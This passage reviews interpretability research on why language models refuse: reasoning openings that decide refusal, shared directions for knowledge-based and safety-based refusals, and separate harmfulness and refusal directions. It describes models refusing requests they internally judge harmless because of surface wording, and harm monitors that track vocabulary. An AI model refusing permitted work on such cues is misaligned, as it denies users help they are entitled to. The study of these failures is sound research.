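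The researchers compared two models on prompts that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on its reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused. For one prompt about identity theft, opening with a remark that someone was asking for this help led to refusal in all 15 continuations, while a close paraphrase led to compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the outcome became clear more gradually.

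In the first result, the model seems to have relied on a surface cue in its own text, since the two openings meant nearly the same thing. The openings had broadly similar effects in a second model that was also trained on text from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The researchers suggest that both models may have picked up the association from that text. If so, a model might also learn to link a red teamer's habits of phrasing to refusal or compliance, although this experiment did not test human-written text.

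GPT-OSS-20B was trained with deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about a written policy. That might explain why its decisions developed more gradually, but the two models also differed in size, design and other training. A gradual decision could also come from several cues adding up, so it doesn't prove that the model was weighing reasons. Because the researchers chose prompts on which the reasoning made a large difference, the results don't show how often one sentence determines the decision in ordinary use.

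### Two grounds for refusing

Other researchers examine a model's hidden embeddings at different layers. They subtract the average embedding for one group of prompts from the average for another. The result, called a direction, indicates how the model's representation differs between the two groups.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used directions to compare refusals made because the model lacks the knowledge to answer with refusals made because the answer could be harmful. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts. For example, the prompts in a set might ask how to find a phone number for a person who doesn't exist, a private individual, and two organizations that publish theirs, with one prompt for each. A model should decline the first two and answer the others.

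In six models, the two kinds of refusal had similar directions. At the layer where they were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The two kinds differed more in later layers, where one was associated with uncertainty and the other with safety and policy. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first determines that it will refuse and then determines why.

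On this account, much of what a model represents when it refuses a harmful request is unrelated to harm, because it also appears when the model doesn't know the answer. A red teamer's stated reason could then mainly affect the later stage, changing how the model explains a refusal but not which requests it refuses. The shared direction might also represent something more useful, such as a problem with the request.

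The researchers kept only sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended, so the data contains no false refusals and can't show what causes them. Finding information at a certain layer also doesn't prove that the model uses it there to make the decision.

### Recognizing harm and refusing anyway

A model could also recognize that a request is harmless and refuse it anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models understand harmfulness or have only learned to refuse. They found one direction in the models' embeddings for harmfulness and another for refusal. They then steered the models by altering the embeddings along each direction as the models ran.

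*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports in its abstract that steering a model along the harmfulness direction could make it interpret a harmless instruction as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to make the model refuse without reversing its judgment of harm. The researchers' online summary adds that a model may refuse an instruction that it internally judges harmless.

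Steering is stronger evidence than similarity between embeddings because researchers change the representation and observe the effect. If the finding is right, a model may refuse a request because of a surface cue even when it has correctly represented the request as harmless. More explanation of why threats are harmful might not fix that, but examples of similar requests that the model should answer could help more.

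But the harmfulness direction may depend partly on words. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites an argument that a direction computed from averages in this way can reflect vocabulary. It also cites a study in which classifiers and internal monitors flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times more often than answered ones. That study attributes this to explicit wording, which made both flags and refusals more likely. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect of wording in the model they studied most closely, where 21 of 24 alarming words shifted the embedding at the end of the prompt in much the same direction.

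Matched prompts could help separate harm from vocabulary. If a harmfulness direction distinguished many pairs like the request for a threat and the frightened user's request, it would have to reflect more than the words each pair shares.

None of these tests can show whether human-written alternatives caused a failure. The models learned from data that was largely unpublished or written by other models, and no study varied who wrote the responses. Researchers could train one copy of a model on full alternatives and another on bare refusals, then compare internal measurements of the two copies as well as their responses. If the first copy's harmfulness direction separated new matched pairs better, the written reasons would probably have improved how it represents harm. If the copies differed only along the refusal direction, the reasons would have changed how readily the model refuses, but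 not how well it recognizes harmful requests.
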